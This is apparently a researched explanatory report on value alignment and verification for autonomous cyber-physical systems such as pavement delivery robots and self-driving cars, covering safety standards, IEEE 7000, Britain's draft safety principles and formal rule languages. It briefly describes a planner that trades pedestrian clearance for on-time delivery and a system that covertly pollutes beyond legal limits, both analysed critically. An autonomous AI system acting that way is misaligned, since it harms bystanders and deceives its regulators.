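# Value alignment for autonomous cyber-physical systems and the engineering standards needed to verify it

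## What autonomous cyber-physical systems are and what verifying values would mean

A cyber-physical system is a machine, or a network of machines, in which software senses and controls physical processes. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, smart medical devices and electricity grids. The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from a public group convened by NIST, the US standards agency, requires only that a system have a flow of decisions and either a flow of information from the physical world or a flow of action to it. Autonomous cyber-physical systems both sense and act, and they act without waiting for a person. Value alignment is the problem of making such machines behave in keeping with what people value. For machines on public streets, this becomes an engineering problem because somebody has to decide, on evidence, whether to allow them there.

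In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2022) describe autonomy scales from aerospace and the car industry that run from level 1, which is essentially human control, to level 5, where the system makes every decision. They argue that trust in an ordinary control system depends mostly on reliability, but that once a machine makes its own decisions, people also want to know whose benefit those decisions serve, a quality the paper calls "beneficiality". One of their examples is a system that covertly pollutes more than the law allows, even though it may be perfectly reliable.

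### A delivery robot and its control loop

One example is a robot that carries meals along a city pavement at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and must stay at least 1.0 m from pedestrians, measured from the edge of its body to the nearest part of the person. These figures are illustrative, but such robots are now ordinary. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that one company, Coco Robotics, had a fleet of roughly 1,000.

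The robot runs a loop many times a second. Cameras and other sensors return raw measurements. Perception software turns these into objects with positions and speeds, such as a pedestrian four metres ahead who is walking towards the robot. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into commands for the actuators (the motors and brakes). The robot moves, the scene changes, and the loop starts again.

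Some parts of this loop, such as perception, are learning-enabled, meaning that their behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now also use foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, for reasoning and planning. It points out that safety requirements concern objects, distances and time, while a camera delivers pixels. The robot's software can therefore apply the 1.0 m rule only to pedestrians that its perception system detects. If the system misses someone, the robot can hit them and the software will still record that it followed the rule.

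### What physical action adds

Software that only writes text can hold back a draft until a filter has checked it, but a moving robot keeps rolling until it brakes. Suppose a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s starts braking half a second after a pedestrian comes into view, then slows at 1.5 m/s². It covers 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m before braking and 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m while braking. To stop 1.0 m short of someone standing still, it has to start reacting 2.5 m away. Stopping takes 1.5 seconds, and a person walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s covers 2.1 m in that time, so the robot has to start reacting 4.6 m away from them.

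So a robot that first detects a standing pedestrian 2 m ahead has not yet broken its clearance rule, but it can no longer keep that clearance by braking alone. Any check based only on the present distance comes too late. This is why NIST treats timing, including the delay between a measurement and the moment the software can use it, as a central architectural concern for such systems.

Physical harm also cannot be undone. In March 2026 a delivery robot from Serve Robotics crashed through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, and two days later a Coco robot hit another shelter. Nobody was hurt. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), Serve then changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters. That change helps protect people at bus stops from later crashes, but it would not have helped anyone injured in the first one.

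Delivery robots also affect passersby, who, unlike the customer and the restaurant, haven't agreed to anything. NIST's list of the roles humans play around cyber-physical systems includes controller, user, consumer of the output, and direct object that the system measures and acts upon. A pedestrian has only the last of these roles. Ardy Kassakhian, a councillor in Glendale, California, complained in a June 2026 report carried by MyJoyOnline that "no one asked us for permission to use the sidewalks". In the same report, Chicago resident John Roberts described his family having to dodge a robot on the only part of the street reserved for walking.

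### Values, norms, requirements, constraints and preferences

Researchers use the term "value alignment" loosely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some researchers meant the matching of objective functions, the numerical scores that a system is designed to maximise. Others stated a broad goal without saying how to reach it, and one group meant a preference among norms. This is a problem for engineering, where testers have to know what kind of thing they are testing.

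A value is something a community considers good or required, such as safety or consideration for pedestrians. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that makes the value more specific, for example that wheeled vehicles on a pavement give way to pedestrians. A requirement is a written statement that someone can check the machine against, such as "the robot shall keep at least 1.0 m clear of pedestrians". A constraint is a limit on permitted states or actions that applies whatever task the machine is pursuing. If d is the distance to the nearest pedestrian, the constraint is d ≥ 1.0 m at every moment, even when the robot is late delivering a meal.

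Unlike constraints, preferences can be outweighed. The customer would like hot food, and a pedestrian might like the robot to pass on the road side. Suppose the designers encode the clearance as a preference, so that the planner loses 5 points for passing too close and gains 6 for arriving on time. If keeping clear of a pedestrian would make the robot late, the highest-scoring plan is to pass too close, and the software is working as written. A constraint would rule out that plan whatever its score, but it may also leave the robot with no permitted way forward on a narrow pavement when someone is coming the other way.

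Engineers can also infer constraints from data instead of starting from a written statement. Inverse constraint learning, for instance, uses human demonstrations to infer the limits the demonstrators seem to have followed.

### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation is checking that those requirements are the right ones for the people affected. A machine can pass the first check and fail the second, as some delivery robots have.

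In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she found a Starship Technologies robot motionless on the kerb ramp on the far side. In her account, which NCDJ carries, she was still in the road when the light turned green for traffic. She squeezed past the robot onto the pavement. The university paused its trial of the robots the same day.

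Suppose the illustrative robot is standing still on that ramp, and the wheelchair user is stuck in the road 1.2 m away. The robot would pass a test of its requirement, because the distance is greater than 1.0 m, but it has left a person in front of moving cars. More tests of the same requirement would never expose the fault, because the requirement itself is incomplete.

The real incident is harder to classify. In The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019), a company spokesman said that the robots are meant to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that one intersection. On that account, the requirement was sound and the robot failed to meet it, which is a failure of verification. Ackerman doubted that any waiting place would avoid the problem. If she was right, a robot with a corrected map would pass its tests and still get in the way.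 The two diagnoses call for different repairs, and it matters who chooses between them.

Fleets add another way to fail validation. ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that a group of Coco robots clogged a Chicago pavement after what the company called a deployment error made several of them reroute at once as they left their station. A clearance rule written for one robot doesn't account for how many others are nearby, so each robot could keep its metre of clearance while the group blocks the way.

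Safety engineers have a fairly recent category for this kind of gap. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers intended, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that the standard therefore doesn't address whether the intended behaviour is itself safe. Its companion, ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles*, 2022), does address that question and lists "insufficiencies of specification" among the sources of hazard.

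### Acceptable risk, operating conditions and the safety case

No test programme can show that a robot will never hurt anyone, and safety engineers do not try to. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". The engineering definition of safety therefore depends on a value judgement. The guide offers no procedure for finding out what those values are, and it lists them alongside cost effectiveness and what is technically achievable. It also defines harm narrowly, as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. This covers the danger to a wheelchair user stuck in the road, but not the inconvenience to a family that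 has to step aside for a robot.

Evidence about a machine holds only for the conditions in which it was gathered. Engineers write those conditions down as an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which they intend the machine to operate. For the delivery robot this might read "dry city pavements at least 2 m wide, in daylight, at up to 1.5 m/s". Knowing which conditions matter is hard. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to the reporter in the GRASP Lab article that bus shelters are easier to detect in winter, when dirt and snow collect on the glass, and harder once rain has washed them. A domain that lists only "city pavements" does not distinguish dirty shelters from clean ones.

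A safety case combines these pieces into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. A sceptical reader must be able to follow the reasoning from the evidence to each claim. For the delivery robot, the top claim might be that it poses an acceptable risk to pedestrians on the pavements of one named district. To support that claim, the safety case needs a justification for why a metre is the right distance, as well as test results.

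### From Asilomar to foundation models

The question in its present form dates from 2017, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for AI. Each had the support of at least 90% of participants, according to the Future of Life Institute, which coordinated them. Under principle 10 of the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviours can be "assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Assurance requires grounds for confidence as well as good behaviour, and those grounds must last as long as the machine does. Principle 6, on safety, more cautiously calls for systems to be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible". Neither principle specifies what would count as assurance, or whose values are meant.

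At about the same time, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million over five years to an engineering project with a similar aim. Janos Sztipanovits of Vanderbilt University led the project, which was on "societal-scale" cyber-physical systems and had partners in Berkeley, Munich and Oldenburg. In Vanderbilt University's *Building social values into the Internet of Things*, he proposed modelling social policies mathematically and feeding them into machines as parameters, so that one product could suit different countries. Otherwise, he thought, each society's norms would end up hard-wired into the systems it built.

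*Science of design for societal-scale cyber-physical systems*, the project's 2019 paper by Sztipanovits, Koutsoukos and colleagues, uses navigation apps to illustrate the difficulty. Routing around congestion saves drivers time and spreads traffic more evenly, but it brings noise, fumes and a higher risk of accidents to residents of once-quiet streets. A parameter could set how much weight those residents are given. Mathematics will not settle whether the service provider should choose that weight or build a system that accommodates policies set in local forums, and the paper leaves the question open.

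Engineers who build a planner by hand can look for the place where a policy parameter would go, but a foundation model has no obvious place for one. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed keeping such models in an assisting role. The model would help build an explicit map of objects and relations, which other software can check, but would not control the machine directly. A separate monitor would watch the learned controller and hand over to a simpler, verified one when a constraint is at risk of being violated. They present this as a research agenda, and its unsolved problems include writing specifications and combining different kinds of evidence.

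### Where a value can go missing

Zheng and colleagues also warn that uncertainty, meaning and assumptions can be lost at every boundary between sensing and action, so a strong benchmark score for one model doesn't prove that the whole machine behaves well. A value passes through more steps than a sensor reading, because it starts with people, before the machine exists, and someone has to put it into words. At this stage, "Be considerate to pedestrians" can become "keep 1.0 m clear", which doesn't cover the blocked ramp.

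Engineers must then put the rule into a form a computer can use. A programmer who formalises it must decide whether it applies to a stationary robot when a pedestrian walks up to it, because the English wording leaves this open. If the system instead learns the rule from demonstrations, the result depends on who gave them and where. People walking quickly through a business district may pass each other at distances that would alarm someone with poor balance.

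A correct rule still fails if the system perceives the facts wrongly. Serve's chief executive said that three sensors failed at once in the company's crash, though the design relied on each to catch the others' mistakes. Acting on the facts is a separate step that can also fail. Wet leaves lengthen the stopping distance, and people can be part of the control loop. In Coco's crash, the company said, poor light made the shelter glass hard to detect, and a remote operator then chose to steer through the shelter to get around a post.

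Evidence can fail to show that a machine has upheld a value, or hide that it has not. Starship said it had completed "positive and thorough" testing with three disability organisations before the Pittsburgh incident on Forbes Avenue. That incident involved a wheelchair, but two of the organisations, Guide Dogs and the Royal National Institute for the Blind, serve people with sight loss. Crash counts can also leave out relevant failures. Policy Options describes a five-day study at Northern Arizona University in 2021 that logged 40 dangerous near-misses between pedestrians and delivery robots, none of which would appear in a record of collisions alone. The robots were to blame in most cases.

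## Turning societal values into written requirements

A rule such as "keep at least 1.0 m clear of pedestrians" rests on earlier decisions that consideration for pedestrians mattered, that distance was a fair way to express it, and that one metre was enough. If nobody wrote down the reasons for these decisions, a pedestrian who finds a metre too close cannot tell which one to challenge.

The most detailed method for recording such decisions is IEEE 7000, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Its working group started in 2016 and, according to the magazine Technology and Society, answered more than a thousand comments over three ballots before the seventh draft won approval in June 2021. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, adopted the text in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The standard covers how a company works and sets no limits on any machine's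 speed, distance or force.

### IEEE 7000 step by step

Sarah Spiekermann, who was vice-chair of the working group, and Till Winkler, who was a member, describe the process in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022). Their steps would apply to the delivery robot roughly as follows.

The team starts by visiting the site and writing a concept of operations, which describes what the machine will do, where and among whom. A study in which students in Vienna assessed a tracking system for a fashion shop with older customers shows why the visit might matter. Students who had first read a list of ethical principles named privacy as the main issue. Others, who skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop, named helpfulness, because the customers cared more about getting staff quickly than about sharing their location. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that such lists prime people's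 answers. However, the groups differed in both the list and the visit, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. For the robot, a morning spent observing the pavement would reveal bus queues, pushchairs and kerb ramps.

Next, the team brings in stakeholders, the people the machine will affect. A "Value Lead", who knows some moral philosophy and engineering, runs the discussions. Customers and restaurants are easy to find, but the robot's team would also need wheelchair users, people with sight loss and the council staff who look after the street.

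The stakeholders then answer three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy. The first, from utilitarianism, is what good and harm would follow if many people used the system. For the robot, this means picturing fifty on one street. The second, from virtue ethics, is how the system would shape people's character over time. The third, from duty ethics, is which principles the team members want to preserve in society, for example that pavements belong to people on foot. Where a culture has its own ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question drawn from it. Across three case studies, stakeholders named an average of 16 to 19 values each, and for one telemedicine start-up, students listed 54 possible harms to values and 63 benefits.

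To make the answers manageable, the team groups them under core values, which people want for their own sake, and value qualities, which are the specific ways a core value is expressed or undermined. Stakeholders rarely name every aspect of a value, so the team also draws on law and philosophy to fill the gaps.

Company leaders and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups. They use seven criteria, including whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the company uses people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. They also consider existing law and ethical guidelines, so the fashion shop might have to move privacy back up the list. Even so, the ranking reflects each value's importance to the organisation. Pedestrians pay a delivery company nothing, so their concerns could slip down the list at this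 step.

Each pairing of a core value and a quality becomes an ethical value requirement, which can be technical or organisational. The team then asks what could stop the machine from meeting that requirement, and designs a control against each threat. The blocked kerb ramp in Pittsburgh could have produced a chain like this one:

| Link in the chain | Illustrative entry for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
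| Core value | Consideration for pedestrians |
| Value quality | Step-free routes stay open |
| Ethical value requirement | The robot shall never wait on a kerb ramp |
| Threat | The map puts a waiting point on the ramp |
| Control | The robot looks for a ramp before it stops, and moves off if it finds one beneath it |

Where health or security is at stake, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and documents the risk that remains. Some requirements depend more on people than on software, such as having enough staff to fetch a stranded robot. A Value Register numbers every link, so an engineer can trace a line in the design back to the value behind it.

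### What following the process can show

Spiekermann and Winkler report work with the telemedicine start-up, the shop's tracking system and UNICEF's Yoma platform. Yoma's chief technology officer estimated that the method changes 80–85% of how one designs a system, and said he would use it again. The telemedicine case went less smoothly because the company had already fixed its business purpose and its managers had limited interest in changing it. The case studies also identified ten times as many harms to values as ordinary development does. This evidence comes from the method's developers and consists mostly of counts of ideas and harms on paper. None of the three systems is a vehicle or a robot, and the reported results do not compare how finished products behaved. An earlier paper, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), said it was not yet known whether the approach would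 succeed.

A company could follow every step and still build a robot that blocks ramps, because conformity depends on holding meetings and producing documents. Like all IEEE standards, the published standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), carries a notice that IEEE standards "do not guarantee or ensure safety". Four years after the standard's approval, *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025), a doctoral research plan, still listed as an open question how to verify that a running system respects the values its designers specified.

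In Spiekermann and Winkler's account, an ethical value requirement can include a measurable threshold that testers can later check the machine against. The register also stays open after launch, so if a value fails to appear in practice, or an unexpected one does, the team runs the analysis again.

This answers the criticism only in part. It works where a team has written a threshold, but each company chooses its own thresholds. One manufacturer could choose a clearance of 1.0 m and another 0.3 m, and both could conform. Outsiders gain a record of why each manufacturer chose its number, which is a good starting point for debating whether the number is right.

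### Ethical hazards in BS 8611

BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that the British Standards Institution first published in 2016, defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and ethical risk combines the harm's likelihood and severity. Designers work through a list of about 20 hazards, including deception, loss of trust and invasion of privacy. For each one, they estimate the risk, choose a way to reduce it and decide how to check that the measure works, for instance through user trials.

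Safety engineers already work this way with brakes and batteries, so they need little new training to use the method. It also covers harms that ISO and IEC's narrower definition leaves out, so a family feeling less at ease on its own street can count as a risk.

Rating that risk is harder. Engineers can estimate how often a brake fails from test records, but there is no agreed scale for lost trust, so two competent teams could rate the same hazard differently. A search for hazards will also tend to miss what people want from a machine. The older shoppers' wish for quick help is not a hazard, and it came up because somebody asked them an open question. A team could sensibly use both documents, taking threats from BS 8611's catalogue for the design stage of IEEE 7000. BS 8611 gives recommendations, so following it proves no more about the finished robot than following IEEE 7000 does.

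### Planning for conflicts between values

A single ranking also has trouble capturing priorities that change with the situation. A passenger may care more about time than fuel on the way to an important meeting, but not on a day out. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) therefore organises design around conflicts, situations where no available option satisfies every relevant goal.

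*Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2025) gives the example of a dog that runs out in front of an autonomous car on a suburban road. The car can swerve towards an oncoming autonomous car that might make room, steer into the roadside barrier, or carry on and injure the dog. The article describes the first two options as risking only material damage, while carrying on harms a living creature.

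In their formal model, taken from earlier work in game theory, each agent has prioritized goals, possible actions, and beliefs that may be wrong. A conflict exists when, given those beliefs, no strategy clearly beats the others at meeting the goals. Hitting the barrier spares the dog but not the car, and carrying on does the reverse. Swerving might spare both, if the other car moves over. If the other car is certain to move over but the first car lacks this information, the conflict exists only in the first car's beliefs, and a radio message would remove it. Designers can also change the available actions, for instance with a lower speed limit on streets where dogs run loose, or relax a goal such as punctuality.

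A car that swerves towards another car to avoid a dog risks only property if nobody in either car can get hurt, and it has a fraction of a second to establish that. A rule that prioritizes animals over property is therefore usable only if it includes a condition about people's safety that the machine can check.

Rakow and colleagues put such conditions into what they call a value-aligned operational design domain. Besides the usual operating conditions, it specifies which goals the machine may sacrifice without asking, and when it must pass the decision to someone else. In their motorway example, the car may decide how to trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow. It enters this mode only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted up to 20% extra travel time, and if the car predicts with 85% confidence that the journey will exceed this,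 it asks the driver what to do.

A version for the delivery robot might let it arrive late but never break the 1.0 m clearance, and have it call a remote operator after waiting 20 seconds on a narrow pavement. A stationary robot can wait for help, but no driver could answer in time to save the dog. For such cases, Rakow and colleagues want the machine to work out the last moment at which an answer would still be useful, and to have a fallback manoeuvre ready.

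Developers also use conflicts to discover values. They start with rough assumptions about what people care about and build a simple model of an encounter, such as a car overtaking a cyclist. A computer search finds cases in which the car behaves legally but the cyclist would still be uncomfortable. Cyclists then review these cases, perhaps as animations with different lighting or road surfaces, and may reveal that spray from puddles bothers them as much as the car's distance. The developers correct the model and repeat the search. They can later use the same cases as tests.

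So far the framework consists of worked examples and an outline architecture, with no results from a running vehicle. It also leaves open how often a machine may override a value before the machine counts as misaligned. One suggestion is a quota, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A tester could check this quota, but the framework gives no reason for choosing half. Conditions like "normal traffic" also need a precise form before software can apply them, and notations such as SLEEC rules (for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms) are meant to provide that form.

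### Britain's draft safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than they would be without them.

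The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles*, a consultation document published on 17 June 2026, recounts how that standard came about. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, had offered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise they disagreed. The commissions left the choice to ministers. When the government of the day proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others feared that the vehicles could not reach this one.

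A call for evidence followed in summer 2025. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summary of responses records 80 replies, 15 of them from individuals. The organisations included 11 road-safety and road-user groups, nine insurers and seven vehicle developers or manufacturers. No disability group replied, although many respondents worried about whether the vehicles would recognise wheelchair users, people with guide dogs and small children.

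The department also paid for six public workshops, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, in Stirling and around the Norfolk village of Acle. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that participants broadly accepted "careful and competent" once they understood that it meant better than average, though they found the phrase ambiguous. Many drivers thought most people already drive this way, but many non-drivers, who described feeling unsafe on the road, did not. Rural groups talked about speed and poor visibility, while urban groups talked about pedestrians. Participants distrusted information from manufacturers and wanted independent certification. They often assumed a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crashes described to them, which is a much stricter test than the government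 intends.

Six workshops cannot measure national opinion, and the researchers recommended testing the wording on a representative sample. The workshops show that people can agree on a phrase but understand it as setting different standards, and that these differences depend partly on whether people are inside or outside a car.

Participants described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom in casualty figures. The ten draft principles mostly do the same. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

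1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users;
2. stay under control at all times, including when something unexpected happens;
3. predict and detect hazards, and respond early;
4. adapt its driving to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions;
6. improve road safety for everyone, with no disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
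7. interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk in a collision;
8. respond safely to the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within its design limits, with a plan for when it might exceed them;
10. suit the territory, so that any comparison with human drivers uses similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

An engineer could not test a vehicle against this list as it stands. The seventh principle, for example, includes being "considerate around pedestrians", a value with no specified distance or speed. Two government agencies are supplying some of the missing detail by adapting the framework that driving examiners use for human learners. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an alternative that defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

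The Act would have allowed a standard higher than "careful and competent". The department chose equivalence because nobody had defined a higher standard, a UN regulation on automated driving uses almost the same phrase, and extra demands would delay vehicles that the department expects to save lives. In support, it cites the crash record of Waymo, a US robotaxi company, but notes that the findings cover one operator in another country.

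It also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it. Proving that vehicles meet such a target takes a great deal of driving, and Britain has no self-driving vehicles deployed at scale, so small trials would not produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. A benchmark is also hard to set, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Finally, collision figures are available only after collisions have happened, but the minister has to decide before the vehicles go into service.

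These are good reasons for testing behaviour first. But the department also assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will make roads safer, and a driving test cannot establish that. The Act therefore provides for an annual report on how the vehicles perform in practice.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The transport-technology body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). No government response appears to have followed by early December, so the ten principles remain proposals. The department is aiming for detailed regulations in the second half of 2027.

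### When a risk counts as acceptable

Britain's sixth principle contains two tests that can give opposite results. Suppose robots replace most of a city's moped couriers. The figures below are invented annual injury counts.

| People injured | Before robots | After robots |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 50 | 10 |
| People in other vehicles | 30 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Replacing the mopeds with robots reduces total injuries by 40% but increases pedestrian injuries by 50%. The robots easily pass a test based on average improvement. There is a strong case for that test, because keeping the mopeds would prevent ten pedestrian injuries but result in fifty more injuries to other people. The objection is that the test treats all injuries as interchangeable, even though couriers are paid for risky work, while pedestrians are not paid and did not agree to the risk.

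British safety law often uses another test, that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Since a Court of Appeal judgment of 1949, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose slowing the robots near doorways would prevent 12 of the 30 pedestrian injuries and cost £240,000 a year in slower deliveries. The company would struggle to argue that £20,000 per injury is grossly disproportionate. If the cost were £60 million a year, or £5 million per injury, the company could make a good case for doing nothing, and pedestrians would be worse off than before the robots came. The test therefore depends on how much a society will pay to prevent an injury, and it does not guarantee pedestrians any particular level of safety.

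A rule against a disproportionate rise in injuries to any one group protects that group only once "disproportionate" is defined, and the draft principles don't define it. If it refers to a group's share of all injuries, the rule can be broken even when no more of that group are hurt. For example, if pedestrian injuries stayed at 20 while total injuries fell from 100 to 50, the pedestrians' share would double from 20% to 40%. Comparing each group's injuries before and after works better, but the figures would also improve if older people were hurt less often on a street because the robots unnerved them and they stopped walking there.

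Of the 59 respondents who answered the question in the 2025 call for evidence, 85% wanted a principle on equality and fairness, and many said that safety should improve for every group of road users, not just on average. Some also asked for incident data broken down by type of road user. Without that breakdown, the city in the example would see only the last row of its table. The sixth principle is also in tension with the decision against numerical targets, because a test drive cannot show whether a vehicle raises the risk to cyclists as a group. That requires injury counts, and if Britain has too little data to judge overall safety, it has even less for each group.

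### Whose values count

Public debate about values in self-driving cars once centred on whom a car should kill when a crash is unavoidable. Visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built by MIT researchers, answered this question for a car with failed brakes. In *Nature* in 2018, Awad and colleagues reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, with clear differences between regions.

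A German government ethics commission had already set out 20 rules in 2017. The rules put human life above animals and property, and forbid choosing between victims based on age, sex or physical or mental condition. They also say that parties who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved, and that no programmed answer to a true dilemma can be beyond ethical question. Awad and colleagues noted that the ban on using age contradicts one of the survey's strongest results. They argued that governments should know where the public is likely to object, not that governments should obey the survey.

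Critics noted that the survey's respondents had chosen to take part and were disproportionately young, male and educated. They also objected that it forced people to choose between victims. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people the option of treating both potential victims equally, and most took it for traits such as age, sex and social status. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objected to the focus on choosing victims. He argued that cars rarely face that choice but decide every day how fast to approach a crossing with a poor view, and that these decisions matter more across a whole fleet. Similarly, a delivery robot will probably never have to choose whom to kill, but it has to decide who waits whenever the pavement narrows.

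Later research has asked the public about this kind of ordinary conduct. For the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a British roads charity, the consultancy Reed Mobility surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops on how a self-driving city bus should behave. It found broad support for several "ethical red lines", including one that vehicles should not take risks to save time or money. This rule translates fairly directly into a requirement, unlike a preference between victims.

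Agreement at this level still leaves open who settles the details. In London, national government, not the city's transport authority, controls the timetable for driverless cars. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses who decides and on what criteria. Christian Wolmar, a transport journalist and long-time sceptic, welcomed its call for more local democratic accountability. In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), he complains that national government has held no informed discussion of the consequences.

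van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, think that disputes like these will never fully close. No authority that selects values can represent everyone, a short list of values is vague while a long one contradicts itself, and values change over time. They conclude that full alignment is impossible, and that designers should ask which failures a society could accept. Their comparison is a playground, where children will fall, so the builders keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. For a robot, the risk that remains should be limited and justified, and the assessment of it should stay open to change. They have in mind robots that keep learning new skills, but the last condition suits a fixed rule just as well. If wheelchair users find that one metre is too close, somebody needs the authority to change the number, and a duty to listen to them.

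## Writing requirements as rules a computer can check

An engineer can read "the robot shall keep at least 1.0 m clear of pedestrians" and know roughly what it means, but a program that checks the robot's behaviour needs a version with exactly one meaning. Engineers can write that version in a formal language, but they must first settle questions that the English sentence doesn't answer. Software can then determine, for any recording of the robot's movements, whether the robot followed the rule. It can also compare the rule with others to look for contradictions.

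### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for quantities that change over time, such as distance and speed. Its basic statements compare a measurement with a number, and its operators add timing. "Always" means that a statement holds at every moment in a given period, "eventually" that it holds at one moment or more, and "until" that it holds up to the moment when some other statement becomes true. Three rules for the delivery robot could read:

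- always, clearance ≥ 1.0 m;
- always, if the robot is on a kerb ramp, then eventually, within 5 seconds, it is off the ramp;
- speed ≤ 0.5 m/s until the pedestrian has passed.

Engineers call a recording of measurements over time a trace. Robustness is the margin by which a trace meets a rule (positive) or breaks it (negative). *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, sets out how to calculate it. For a basic statement like "clearance ≥ 1.0 m", robustness is the measurement minus the threshold. For an "always" rule, it is the lowest of these margins over the period, and for an "eventually" rule, it is the highest. An "until" rule requires one statement to hold until a second one does. For each moment when the second statement might take over, the program takes the lower of that statement's margin at that moment and the first statement's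 lowest margin before it. Robustness is the highest of the resulting values.

Suppose the robot passes someone and records four clearances:

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 1.8 m | 1.4 m | 0.9 m | 1.3 m |
| Margin over 1.0 m | +0.8 m | +0.4 m | −0.1 m | +0.3 m |

The robustness of "always, clearance ≥ 1.0 m" is the lowest margin, −0.1 m. The robot therefore broke the rule, coming 10 cm too close at the worst moment.

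The robustness value tells a developer more than a pass or a fail would. A trace with a robustness of 0.02 m passes, but if the sensors can misjudge distance by 0.2 m, the person may have been only 0.82 m away. A trace can also miss violations that occur between readings. A robot and a pedestrian approaching each other at a combined 2.9 m/s close 29 cm in a tenth of a second, so the distance could briefly dip below 1.0 m between two consecutive readings of 1.1 m.

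The rule also has a flaw that better sensing would not fix. If the robot had already stopped by the third reading and the pedestrian brushed past it, the trace would still fail. No robot could guarantee a pass, because anyone can walk up to a parked machine. An engineer might therefore write "always, clearance ≥ 1.0 m or speed = 0". A stopped robot would then pass when someone walks up to it, but so would one that stops and blocks a kerb ramp, so blocking a ramp needs a separate rule.

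### SLEEC rules

Temporal logic is difficult for the lawyers, carers and ethicists who often know most about the values at stake. SLEEC rules, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, are written in a restricted form of English instead. They follow the pattern "*when* something happens, *then* the machine responds, *unless* an exception applies". A rule can include a time limit, and an exception can have its own response.

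Even this simple form needs exact definitions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a rule that a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. In logic, "unless" is commonly read as "or", which can make a chain of exceptions inconsistent. The SLEEC language avoids this by following the last exception that applies, so the robot opens the curtains for a user who is both undressed and highly distressed.

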